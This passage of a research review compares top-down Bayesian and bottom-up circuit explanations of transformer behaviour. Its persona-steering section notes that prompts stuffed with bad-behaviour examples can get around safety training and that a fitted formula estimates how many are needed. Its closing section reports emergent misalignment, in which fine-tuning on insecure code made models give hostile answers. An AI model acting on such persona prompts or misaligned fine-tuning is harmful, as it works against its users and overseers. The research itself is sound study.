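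The full transformer also lost its ability to copy when the penalty was heavier on attention than on the MLP. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, however, a penalty on all the weights, or on the MLP layers alone, seemed to preserve copying. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single penalty on the whole network affects its copying and memorizing circuits in ways that are hard to separate, which might explain the difference.

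## Whether predicting behaviour explains it

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues uses a small transformer's training tasks and the length of its training to predict what it will do. Nothing in the formula corresponds to a weight or an attention head, so it is debatable whether it explains the network's behaviour or only describes it compactly. Psychologists had much the same debate in 2011 and 2012 about Bayesian models of the human mind. Some of their arguments apply unchanged to neural networks, but others are much weaker here because researchers know exactly what data a network has seen and what loss its training reduces.

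### The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Bayesian models of the mind are usually rational analyses that also specify a person's prior expectations. Jones and Love (2011), in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, distinguished two ways of using such models. One, which they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, neglects psychological mechanisms, and they thought this limited it as a theory. The other, Bayesian Enlightenment, combines rational analysis with mechanisms. Chater, Griffiths and others replied that nobody held the fundamentalist view.

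Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that Bayesian models of the mind are too flexible. A modeller chooses a prior, a likelihood (how probable each observation would be if a hypothesis were true) and often a utility function (how much each outcome is worth). If the predictions don't fit, the modeller can change any of these and still report that people are nearly optimal. Bowers and Davis also objected that modellers rarely compare these models with simpler ones. A mind that is merely good at a task will behave much like an optimal one, so a good fit is weak evidence that the mind is optimal.

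Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered that Bayesian modellers use optimality as a tool and seldom conclude that people are optimal. If we assume that people respond optimally to a problem, the problem determines the predicted response, so all the model's claims are about the problem. They agreed that nobody can falsify the Bayesian framework as a whole, but said the same of the idea that thought emerges from networks of simple units. Only specific models can be falsified. Every kind of model has adjustable parts, but Bayesian modellers at least have to state theirs. For example, the ease with which people recognize a word is proportional to the logarithm of its frequency. Some network models of reading have the logarithm built in because it fits the data, whereas a Bayesian model, the Bayesian Reader,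 explains the effect by using a word's frequency as its prior probability.

Griffiths and colleagues compared functional and mechanistic models to two explanations of how birds fly. A physicist uses aerodynamics and a biologist uses muscles and bones, and neither explanation has to be rejected if the other's model fits better. Griffiths and colleagues expect a correct mechanistic model to fit better, because a functional one leaves out the quirks of the mechanism.

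In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) accepted that all models have free parameters. They still objected that a good fit doesn't single out one prior, since another combination of assumptions would probably fit as well. They pointed out that the designer of the Bayesian Reader was willing to add other factors to its prior, such as the age at which people learn a word, if that was needed to fit the data. They would be impressed instead by a new prediction that non-Bayesian models miss.

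### Which objections apply to networks

Researchers who study people have to guess at part of the environment and the goal. Zednik notes in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* that when the optimal solution and the behaviour disagree, researchers often adjust their description of the environment until the two match. This adjustment is one of the main sources of flexibility in such explanations, and it is much harder to make with a network, because the experimenters generated the training data and chose the loss. They can therefore calculate the advantage of memorizing in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula.

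The prior is still a problem, because Wurgaft and colleagues chose the measure of complexity themselves and increased the size of one program where the formula failed. This is the kind of repair that Bowers and Davis had in mind, though Wurgaft and colleagues reported it openly.

A better approach is to measure the prior separately. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of how people predict everyday quantities, in which the researchers measured how those quantities are distributed and used the results as priors. They also mention that a network's learning algorithm can be interpreted as a prior on its weights. If so, the preference for simple solutions is a property of the optimizer and the network's design, and researchers can study it without looking at the behaviour they want to explain. Carroll and colleagues tried this with the local learning coefficient, and Marty and colleagues by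 training networks on one clue at a time. Neither has yet produced a measured prior that predicts when a transformer will switch from generalizing to memorizing.

The choice of candidate strategies is a more serious weakness. In the two-urn example, a network that gives a third red ball a probability of 0.81 could be averaging the two predictors equally or following a third rule that gives the same number. Checking many sequences makes a coincidence less likely, but doesn't help if the third rule agrees with a candidate strategy on all the training data. Singh and colleagues found a strategy like this, the hybrid of memory and copying, only because they tested the network on sequences that never occurred in training.

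Carroll and colleagues' analysis used neither predictor but also found the difference between them, which is some evidence that the two predictors were not simply imposed on the regression networks. However, many other strategies would also be consistent with that analysis.

*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises two related problems for Bayesian psychology, the selection of tasks and the selection of models, and both matter here. Wurgaft and colleagues used tasks for which the two ideal predictors have exact formulas. Nguyen and Reddy had earlier used a noise-free version of one of those tasks, and the formula gives the wrong answer for that version. A high average fit over the chosen tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well the formula would do on others.

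The best defence of the formula is that it has few parameters and makes predictions. It also fits held-out data, although these came from the same maps as the data used for fitting. Predicting a new context length or network width from the old parameters would be a harder test. The prediction that the time to transience grows faster than the number of tasks comes closer to what Bowers and Davis asked for, since it was not built in and longer training runs confirmed it. However, simpler non-Bayesian models might also predict this effect.

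The comparison with bird flight also has limits. The formula can conflict with what happens in a particular network, as the effect of the random seed in Nguyen and Reddy's task showed, whereas aerodynamics and anatomy don't conflict about whether a particular bird will take off. Even if the seed's effect is a quirk of the machinery, it determines whether the network generalizes at all, which is the behaviour the theory is supposed to explain.

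### Starting from the procedure

*Resource-rational analysis* is a common compromise. It derives the best behaviour for a system with limited time, memory or computing power, rather than for an ideal system. Wurgaft and colleagues do a loose version of this when they fit exponents.

Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, doubts that adding limits to a rational theory is enough. If the theory has too few constraints, so will an approximation of it. People also fall short of the optimum for reasons other than limited capacity, and in some decision tasks more sophisticated thinking makes them do worse. A single capacity limit can't account for all the ways people differ.

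The Muon experiments support this point for networks, because changing the optimizer changed what a network learned without changing its size. A complexity penalty refitted to the new optimizer would reflect how the weights move rather than how much the network can store.

Love recommends starting with a model of the procedure, which researchers can compare both with the optimal solution and with measurements of the brain. In one case, Love and collaborators took a model that learns categories by grouping similar items and fitted it to the behaviour of people learning a rule with exceptions. Two internal quantities of the model, how familiar an item was and how large a correction followed feedback, then matched the pattern of activity in a brain region important for memory, a check that the behaviour alone could not have provided.

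Nguyen and Reddy's model of a race between copying and memorizing is close to this ideal. It has only a few quantities, and researchers can look for them in the network's attention. It is also easier to refute than the claim that networks have a general preference for simplicity, because it would have been wrong if copying had taken the same time to form in short and long contexts.

### Complete access to the parts

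Love also imagines a scanner that records the exact state of every neuron at every moment, and argues that its data alone would not show how to teach children or treat depression. Researchers who study neural networks already have the equivalent of this scanner. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording explored the same situation in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, ran three video games on it, and analysed it with standard methods from neuroscience.

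One method was to remove transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped *Donkey Kong* but left another game working, which in a brain might suggest that the part was specialized for *Donkey Kong*. But a transistor does a simple, general job, such as one step in adding two numbers, and it can matter to only one game because of the instructions that game uses. The methods found real patterns in the chip but didn't show how it processes information. This is a weakness of those methods rather than of mechanistic explanation, since engineers do explain the chip by its parts. They know which groups of transistors form an adder or store a number, and what each group contributes to running a program.

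A similar mistake is easy to make with language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small model which of two cities was a country's capital, and selected 12 neurons that seemed important for the answer. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like part of a circuit for recalling capitals.

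Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with values recorded on other capital questions, and the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the country, so they could not supply much information about any particular capital. The model needed the constant signal they provided, much as *Donkey Kong* needed certain transistors. Comparing the chosen neurons with random ones had not revealed this.

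### Whether circuit explanations are unique

A common argument against top-down models is that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour can't identify the mechanism. Anderson regarded this as a reason to prefer rational analysis. Love quotes Anderson's view that "all mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription are the same". Recent work suggests that researchers who look inside the network also face a version of this problem.

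Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign logical operations such as AND and OR to the neurons that fitted the neurons' activity, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also searched the network for two proposed algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

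This problem was worse in larger networks. The typical number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Language models show something similar. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. After finding one circuit, they searched for another that shared as few connections with it as possible. The two had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common, and each chose the right name every time with all other connections switched off. They also found a circuit with just three connections, but none of the three was essential, since the search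 could find other good circuits that left out any given one. They conclude that several mechanisms for the same task coexist during normal operation.

Their own measurements make that conclusion less certain. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. Yet the remaining network still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are especially important, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. In both cases, a circuit's ability to do the task alone doesn't show that it does the task in the complete network. *Position* (2026), which reviews causal claims about circuits, lists a similar, often unstated assumption that overwriting part of a network's activity does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit.

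Researchers' methods for matching networks to algorithms can also make a match too easy to find. A network is usually said to carry out an algorithm if changing its internal activity has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. This requires a rule for translating activity into variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rule can be as complicated as we like, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The paper reports perfect matches on the task of completing sentences with names, even for untrained language models with random weights. Simple translation rules avoid this problem, but then the result depends on assuming that networks store information in a simple way. The translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, which is useful for studies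 of training because it reflects a real change in the network, even though the existence of a match proved little.

Several explanations can fit the same network equally well, and how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants to control a network might be content with any circuit that works. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the issue as a statistical problem in which the available evidence can't distinguish between the candidate explanations. It shows a case where adding experiments on single components rules out all but one.

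A network's training history can provide further evidence of this kind. Two circuits that work equally well in the finished network may form at different times, or respond differently if researchers hold one part fixed during training. Singh and colleagues' account of copying and memory had to fit both kinds of experiment, so it is better supported than a circuit found by removing connections from one finished model. But nobody has listed the alternatives to it the way Méloux and colleagues did for XOR, and doing so would be impossible for a network of that size.

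### What philosophers count as an explanation

On the mechanist view, we explain a behaviour by describing the parts that produce it, what each part does, and how they are organized. Zednik discusses a strict version of this view, in which a model explains a behaviour only if its variables correspond to features of the mechanism and its equations correspond to causal relations between those features. A model may leave out details, which makes it a *mechanism sketch*, but what it includes must be correct. Nguyen and Reddy's model is a plausible sketch by this standard, but the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues is not, because it relies on a compressed Python file, which corresponds to nothing inside a transformer.

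The formula can still be useful to a mechanist. Zednik interprets all of Marr's levels as questions about mechanisms, including the "why" question that the formula addresses, and holds that a full explanation must answer every one. Griffiths and colleagues similarly argue that even if scientists had identified every process in the mind and brain, they would still not know why people have these mechanisms and not others, or whether one simple theory accounts for them all.

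Bechtel and Shagrir add that listing parts is not enough even to explain how something works. Engineers and biologists look for *design principles*, patterns of organization that have the same effect whatever the parts are made of. For instance, two genes that suppress each other can form a switch that takes a strong signal to turn on and then stays on until the signal becomes quite weak. Other components arranged the same way would behave the same way. Without such principles, researchers could explain each system only by simulating it in full.

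The mathematics of training includes principles that explain behaviour in different kinds of network. For example, multiplying small strengths together delays learning in both deep linear networks and induction circuits. This explains a plateau in a way that a complete list of the weights at every step would not.

### What each account can answer

The philosopher James Woodward's *interventionism* judges an explanation by the what-if questions it lets us answer. We should be able to use an explanation of why a network memorized its training data to work out what would have happened if that data or some other condition had been different. This test doesn't favour any of Marr's levels in advance. It also makes it less troubling that more than one circuit explanation can fit, because two explanations that give the same answers are equally useful, and we can run an experiment to decide between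 them when their answers differ.

Researchers can find out how almost any change in training conditions affects a neural network by making the change and training again. This alone doesn't explain the effect, just as repeating an experiment doesn't explain its result. A useful account lets researchers predict the effect before they retrain, and for more than one network.

| What if we... | Which accounts give an answer? | Has anyone checked? |
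|---|---|---|
| change the training data? | Rational analysis, for the number of tasks. The race model, for context length and the balance of labels. | Yes, and the trends were mostly right. But making the tasks' distribution less irregular delayed memorizing in a way that file size and loss don't explain. |
| change the random seed? | The race model and other accounts based on gradient flow. | Yes. Runs near the threshold split into two groups, as predicted. |
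| change the optimizer? | Gradient flow. | Yes, for Muon in small networks. |
| make the network wider? | Speed and capacity both suggest that it will need more tasks before it generalizes. Rational analysis needs a new fit. | Researchers have measured the effect in several tasks, but it doesn't separate the explanations. |
| remove a component? | Circuit analysis. | Yes, often, though other components can make up for the loss. |
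| test the network on new inputs? | Rational analysis, if the list of strategies is complete. Circuit analysis, if the same circuit is still in use. | Partly. Park and colleagues predicted performance on new Markov chains, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to familiar tasks. |

Rational analysis works best when the experimenter changes the number of tasks, because the loss and the complexity of memorizing both depend on that number. It can't predict the effect of removing a component, nor can an account of only the finished circuit predict the effect of changing the optimizer. Some experiments, such as the one in which Singh and colleagues made copying persist by using identical images, can't distinguish between the accounts.

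Answers about removing components are less general than they may seem. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz then copied in the values that 12 neurons had taken when the model was asked the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the models favour the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the line between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

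The same neurons had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the question, but much weaker effects on questions about other subjects. An explanation based on these neurons would therefore cover what-if questions about one fact and its rewordings, but would reveal little about how the model combines two facts in general.

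## Whether the explanations carry over to large language models

Researchers can write down the ideal predictor for balls drawn from urns and measure how far a network is from it. They can't do this for English text, because nobody knows the process that generates it. Top-down accounts of language models therefore tend to make weaker claims, such as which of two similar tasks will be harder for a model. Bottom-up accounts carry over better, since researchers can still inspect the weights of any model whose developer publishes them. But a complete circuit analysis takes too much work for a model with billions of weights, so most researchers track coarser quantities.

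### Errors predicted from the training objective

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) is the best-known top-down study of language models. Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it. The paper predicted that language models would favor common answers, and this preference made GPT-4 better at counting 30 letters than 29. It also affected how well GPT-4 decoded the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words.

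The prediction rests on Bayesian reasoning. A model that is unsure which output is correct can consider how probable each candidate is as a piece of text, so probable outputs benefit whenever there is any doubt. The probability of the input should matter less often, because it matters only when the task requires knowledge that the model gets from experience with that particular input. As predicted, output probability had a substantial effect in the early results, while input probability had a minor effect in only one model. The paper doesn't claim that language models calculate a prior and a likelihood.

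In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems at length before answering. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

Earlier models did much better on common versions of a task than on rare ones, and this second effect was smaller in o1. It got nearly everything right when forming acronyms from either the first letters of words or, as is rarer, the second letters, but it used far more text to reason about the rare version. The gap in accuracy returned when the researchers made a task harder. For instance, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

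McCoy and colleagues argue that these results fit their approach, because o1's training rewarded reasoning and probably also included a lot of text prediction. That is plausible, but it makes the approach harder to test, because almost any mixture of old and new behaviour would fit if there are two training objectives and no way to say how much each matters.

### Counting, from the outside and the inside

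Newer models count short lists well but still have trouble with longer ones. In *The Position Curse* (2026), models from the Qwen3.5 family counted sequences of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion weights and 100% at 9 billion. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical symbols. The models were reliable up to some length and then failed abruptly, typically at about 50 symbols and at 627 in the best case.

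Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, whatever the true count, as a preference for common strings would produce. Others were wrong by exactly 100, which is harder to explain that way. In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on typically didn't change the limit, although the models used about 224 times as much text. This test differs from the original and is unusually hard for a model that reasons in writing, because the model can't link a note such as "40 so far" to a particular place in a row of identical symbols.

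A more direct problem for the top-down account comes from Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights was right every time on one group of ten-item lists but only 5% of the time when there were eleven items. When the correct answer was odd, it often gave a nearby even number instead. A Llama model did better on odd lengths than on even ones, and its wrong answers were nearly always too small. An OLMo model tended to give one of a few middling numbers.

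If these errors came only from how common each number is in ordinary text, models trained on broadly similar text should make similar errors. The researchers also checked how often numbers appeared in a sample of 50,000 documents from OLMo's training mix, but the frequencies didn't account for the wrong answers OLMo gave most often. The training objective may explain why a model tends to give familiar answers when it is uncertain, but it doesn't explain which answers a particular model tends to give.

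Ait Hou and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of that activity fitted to predict some quantity. When a model gave the wrong count, the probe could still recover the right one in 85% to 96% of cases. So the information was present but did not determine the answer. Dai and Fan found something similar in six open models. For counts beyond each model's limit, a signal in the early layers still rose with the true count, while in the last layer it fell.

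These findings suggest that the error arises when the model produces its answer, not when it reads the list, which is roughly what we would expect from *Embers of Autoregression*. They don't prove this, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Dai and Fan edited the count that a probe could read at the end of the prompt, the model's answer stayed the same.

Two Qwen models and a Gemma model all tended to turn odd counts into even ones. Reversing and halving the output of one late MLP layer corrected 20% to 25% of these errors in the Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma. Behaviour alone would have given no reason to expect this difference. Even in Qwen, applying the change to all the lists made 182 correct answers wrong and corrected 84 wrong ones.

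### A Bayesian formula for prompts and steering

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure language models' priors in isolation. They gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The strings contained no hidden message, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. The models still clearly preferred some shifts, and these preferences differed between models. Cheng and colleagues treat this prior as a summary of behaviour and don't assume that the models use Bayesian inference.

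In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) built a formula that predicts when a model's behaviour will switch. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, whether it would say various statements. Before each question, they placed up to 128 examples answered in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. With enough examples, the model began to answer in that style.

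They combined this with *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity. To get the list, they averaged the activity over prompts that matched the persona, did the same for prompts that didn't, and took the difference. Their formula gives the log-odds that the model adopts the persona:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{persona})}{p(\text{no persona})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

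Here $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $m$ is the strength of steering, and $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. The other three numbers are fitted. Examples act as evidence, though each one counts for less than the one before, and steering acts as a change to the prior. The last term has the same form as the evidence term in the formula for transience, but $N$ there was the number of training steps.

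Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b=-5$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 25 examples, because $\sqrt{25}=5$. Steering towards it with $m=1$ reduces this to 9, and steering away with $m=-1$ raises it to 49. A small amount of steering can therefore greatly change how many examples are needed.

The researchers fitted the formula without data from some steering strengths, then used it to predict the model's behaviour at those strengths. The predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the real ones across five personas, and the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. People can get around a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, and the formula could be useful in practice because it estimates how many examples that takes.

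The test was fairly easy, since most of the steering strengths left out of the fit lay between strengths included in it. The formula also fails when steering is very strong. It fits the average over many prompts better than individual answers, and it allows only two possibilities. In some models, including phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The studies by McCoy and colleagues and by Bigelow and colleagues examine models after training. In the persona experiments, the weights stay fixed, and the model's behaviour shifts only when the prompt or the steering changes. The two formulas' resemblance is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that a language model's pretraining follows the same law. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes the general point that a network's predictions can follow Bayes' rule even if gradient descent didn't update its weights that way.

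Bayesian behaviour also doesn't have to come from Bayesian calculations inside the model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that many different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so a model can choose well without representing the beliefs that would justify its choices.

### Pretraining from the outside

Some top-down studies examine training itself, though they use simpler reference points than an ideal predictor. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Many of the checkpoints came from Pythia, a family of open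 models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training.

For each checkpoint, they recorded the probability the model gave to each of about 78,000 words in sentences it had not seen. They then tried to predict these probabilities from three simple quantities: how common the word is, its *5-gram* probability (how often it follows the previous four words in a large collection of text), and how similar its meaning is to the meanings of the words before it.

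All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first followed overall word frequency. Next, the influence of word frequency fell and that of 5-grams rose, and then both changed more slowly. When word frequency mattered most, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. They explained at least half throughout training, except in the first steps.

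The researchers also trained a transformer and two networks that don't use standard attention, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of the three had a correlation of at least 0.93. This is good evidence for the top-down claim that the data and the objective largely determine the order of learning, at least for the early phases and for models of this size (130 to 169 million weights).

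The researchers can describe the phases but can't calculate when each will begin, because they fitted the influence of each quantity separately at every checkpoint. Model size doesn't consistently predict the timing either. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later. To match the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the account would have to derive the changing influences from the loss and complexity of each rule.

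The fit also worsened most in the largest models, as they began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests. The simple rules therefore account least well for the abilities that give larger models this advantage, which are the ones people most want to understand.

### Features inside the same models

Other researchers have looked inside the Pythia checkpoints for *features*, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to something recognizable, such as plural nouns. Features are hard to match across checkpoints because training keeps changing how the network represents things. To match them, researchers use a *crosscoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild the activity of several checkpoints from one shared list of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has its own strength at each checkpoint, so researchers can see when it appears, grows or fades.

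In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Very early in training, the loss fell quickly while few new features formed. By the end of this period, the loss was close to the lowest possible for a model that predicts using only the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) and pairs of tokens. Most features began to form at around step 1,000.

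This matches the behaviour that Michaelov and colleagues observed. Their study shows that the early phase occurs in several kinds of network, which the crosscoder study could not show because it examined the features of only one model family. The crosscoders show that the end of this phase coincides with a large internal reorganization. Most features had almost unrelated directions before and after step 1,000, and then rotated only gradually.

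Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect performance. On simple tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk", removing a few dozen features was enough to ruin performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it. Different features mattered most at different points in training. The researchers also had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to form later, but the correlation was only 0.31. This only weakly supports a simplicity bias at the level of features, because the ratings reflect what looks complex to a reader rather than what is hard for a transformer to build.

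Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders on a Pythia model, an OLMo model and a multilingual BLOOM model, each with about a billion weights. They compared two or three checkpoints at a time and estimated how much each feature contributed to making verbs agree with their subjects.

In the Pythia model, accuracy on this task rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text. At about 2 million tokens per step, that is roughly steps 60 to 2,000, a range that includes the turning point Ge and colleagues found. Accuracy then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing. Early on, many of the important features detected particular word fragments, such as "-ans". Later ones detected grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. In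 BLOOM, features shared by several languages replaced some single-language features, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

Someone who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the model had finished learning agreement after less than 2% of its training. It is less clear whether the later changes matter beyond this task. Bayazit and colleagues looked only at the middle layer, interpreted the features partly by judgment, and estimated most effects from gradients instead of removing each feature.

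### Predicting when induction forms

Induction heads are the circuit that best connects this work to the small transformers. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so it should form later. In the larger Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found that features responding to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is the expected order, but it is only a correlation, since nobody clamped one part during training to see how the other would form.

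*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) attempts to predict when induction forms. It uses a law from the physics of crystals, which start to form in a solution only once the concentration passes a threshold and then form at a steeply increasing rate. The researchers fitted the law's constant to five Pythia models, fixed it before measuring any others, and then predicted the timing for six more models. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time, a margin set in advance, and the median error was 5%.

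This is an advance on earlier progress measures, which couldn't predict timing. The advance is narrower than the six-out-of-six result suggests, because five of the new models were Pythia models trained on a version of the same data with duplicates removed. The prediction also covers only induction.

In the same study, the models' ability to use context in real text appeared at almost the same time as the induction mechanism. The ability to learn new labels from examples in the prompt appeared much later, after about 12,400 steps in a model with 160 million weights and just under 4,000 in models with 410 million and 1 billion. A model with 70 million weights still lacked it when training ended at 143,000 steps. The researchers describe this as a limit on capacity. It resembles the upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues proposed for Markov chains, except that here the small model fails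 to learn the flexible skill rather than the memorized one.

The skill appeared after about five times as many training steps as the mechanism, which would put induction at roughly step 800 in the two larger models. The induction features that Ge and colleagues found appeared far later. Their model was bigger, but a more likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Ge and colleagues looked in one middle layer for features that respond to particular repeated phrases, and a model could have a working general mechanism for copying long before it has many of these features. A developer who wants to use "the formation of induction" as a milestone would first have to specify how to measure it.

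Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary around a solution, without choosing a circuit in advance. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated it throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, which is tiny by current standards. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. The model first learned common pairs of words, then learned longer phrases, then formed previous-token heads, and finally formed induction heads. These steps roughly matched the stages. The coefficient can therefore indicate that something in the network is changing when the loss looks smooth, but researchers still have to find out what it is.

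None of these studies directly tests transience in language models. Ge and colleagues found that most features, once formed, lasted through more than 60% of the checkpoints, so later features did not replace early ones wholesale. But a feature can survive after the model has stopped using it. Even the 12-layer transformer that Singh and colleagues tested learned from images of characters, so the evidence for transience still comes from artificial tasks.

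### Emergent misalignment

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it can produce a change much like the choice between a narrow and a general strategy in small transformers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a general one (behave badly) would fit the training data, and the model had at least partly learned the general one.

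Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, made the effect easier to study. They fine-tuned smaller open models on bad advice, for example about medicine, and found the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. They also produced it with a very small *adapter*, a set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The smallest adapter changed the output of one layer along a single direction, so they could follow that direction from checkpoint to checkpoint. The direction turned sharply during a short part of training, and this turn corresponded to an abrupt change in the model's behaviour.

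This part of the work is bottom-up, and it shows how the change happens but not why the model learns the general rule rather than a narrow one. To investigate why, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), by the same group, compares the two solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To get a narrow one, the group had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other topics. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller weights, and random changes to its weights damaged it less.

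Both differences have counterparts in the explanations of small networks. The smaller weights make the general solution efficient in Varma and colleagues' sense, and its tolerance of disturbance suggests a low learning coefficient. The general solution plausibly has this advantage because pretraining has already given the model a representation of harmful behaviour in general, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen it, whereas bad behaviour confined to medicine requires the model to learn an exception. If so, the relevant kind of simplicity depends on what the model learned in pretraining and can't be calculated from the fine-tuning data alone.

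The preference for simple solutions explains the result after the fact, but the result would have been hard to predict, because researchers learned of the general solution only by asking the model questions on other topics.

On the top-down account, someone monitoring a fine-tuning run has reason to ask such questions from the start, because both rules fit the training examples and the training loss can't be used to tell which one the model is learning. The bottom-up account suggests asking them most often when the adapter's direction turns sharply, since the model's behaviour may then be changing or about to change. Researchers have shown this link for small adapters trained on data chosen to be harmful. In an ordinary run, with many more weights changing and no known fault in the data, a sharp turn could just as well mean that the model is learning something useful.
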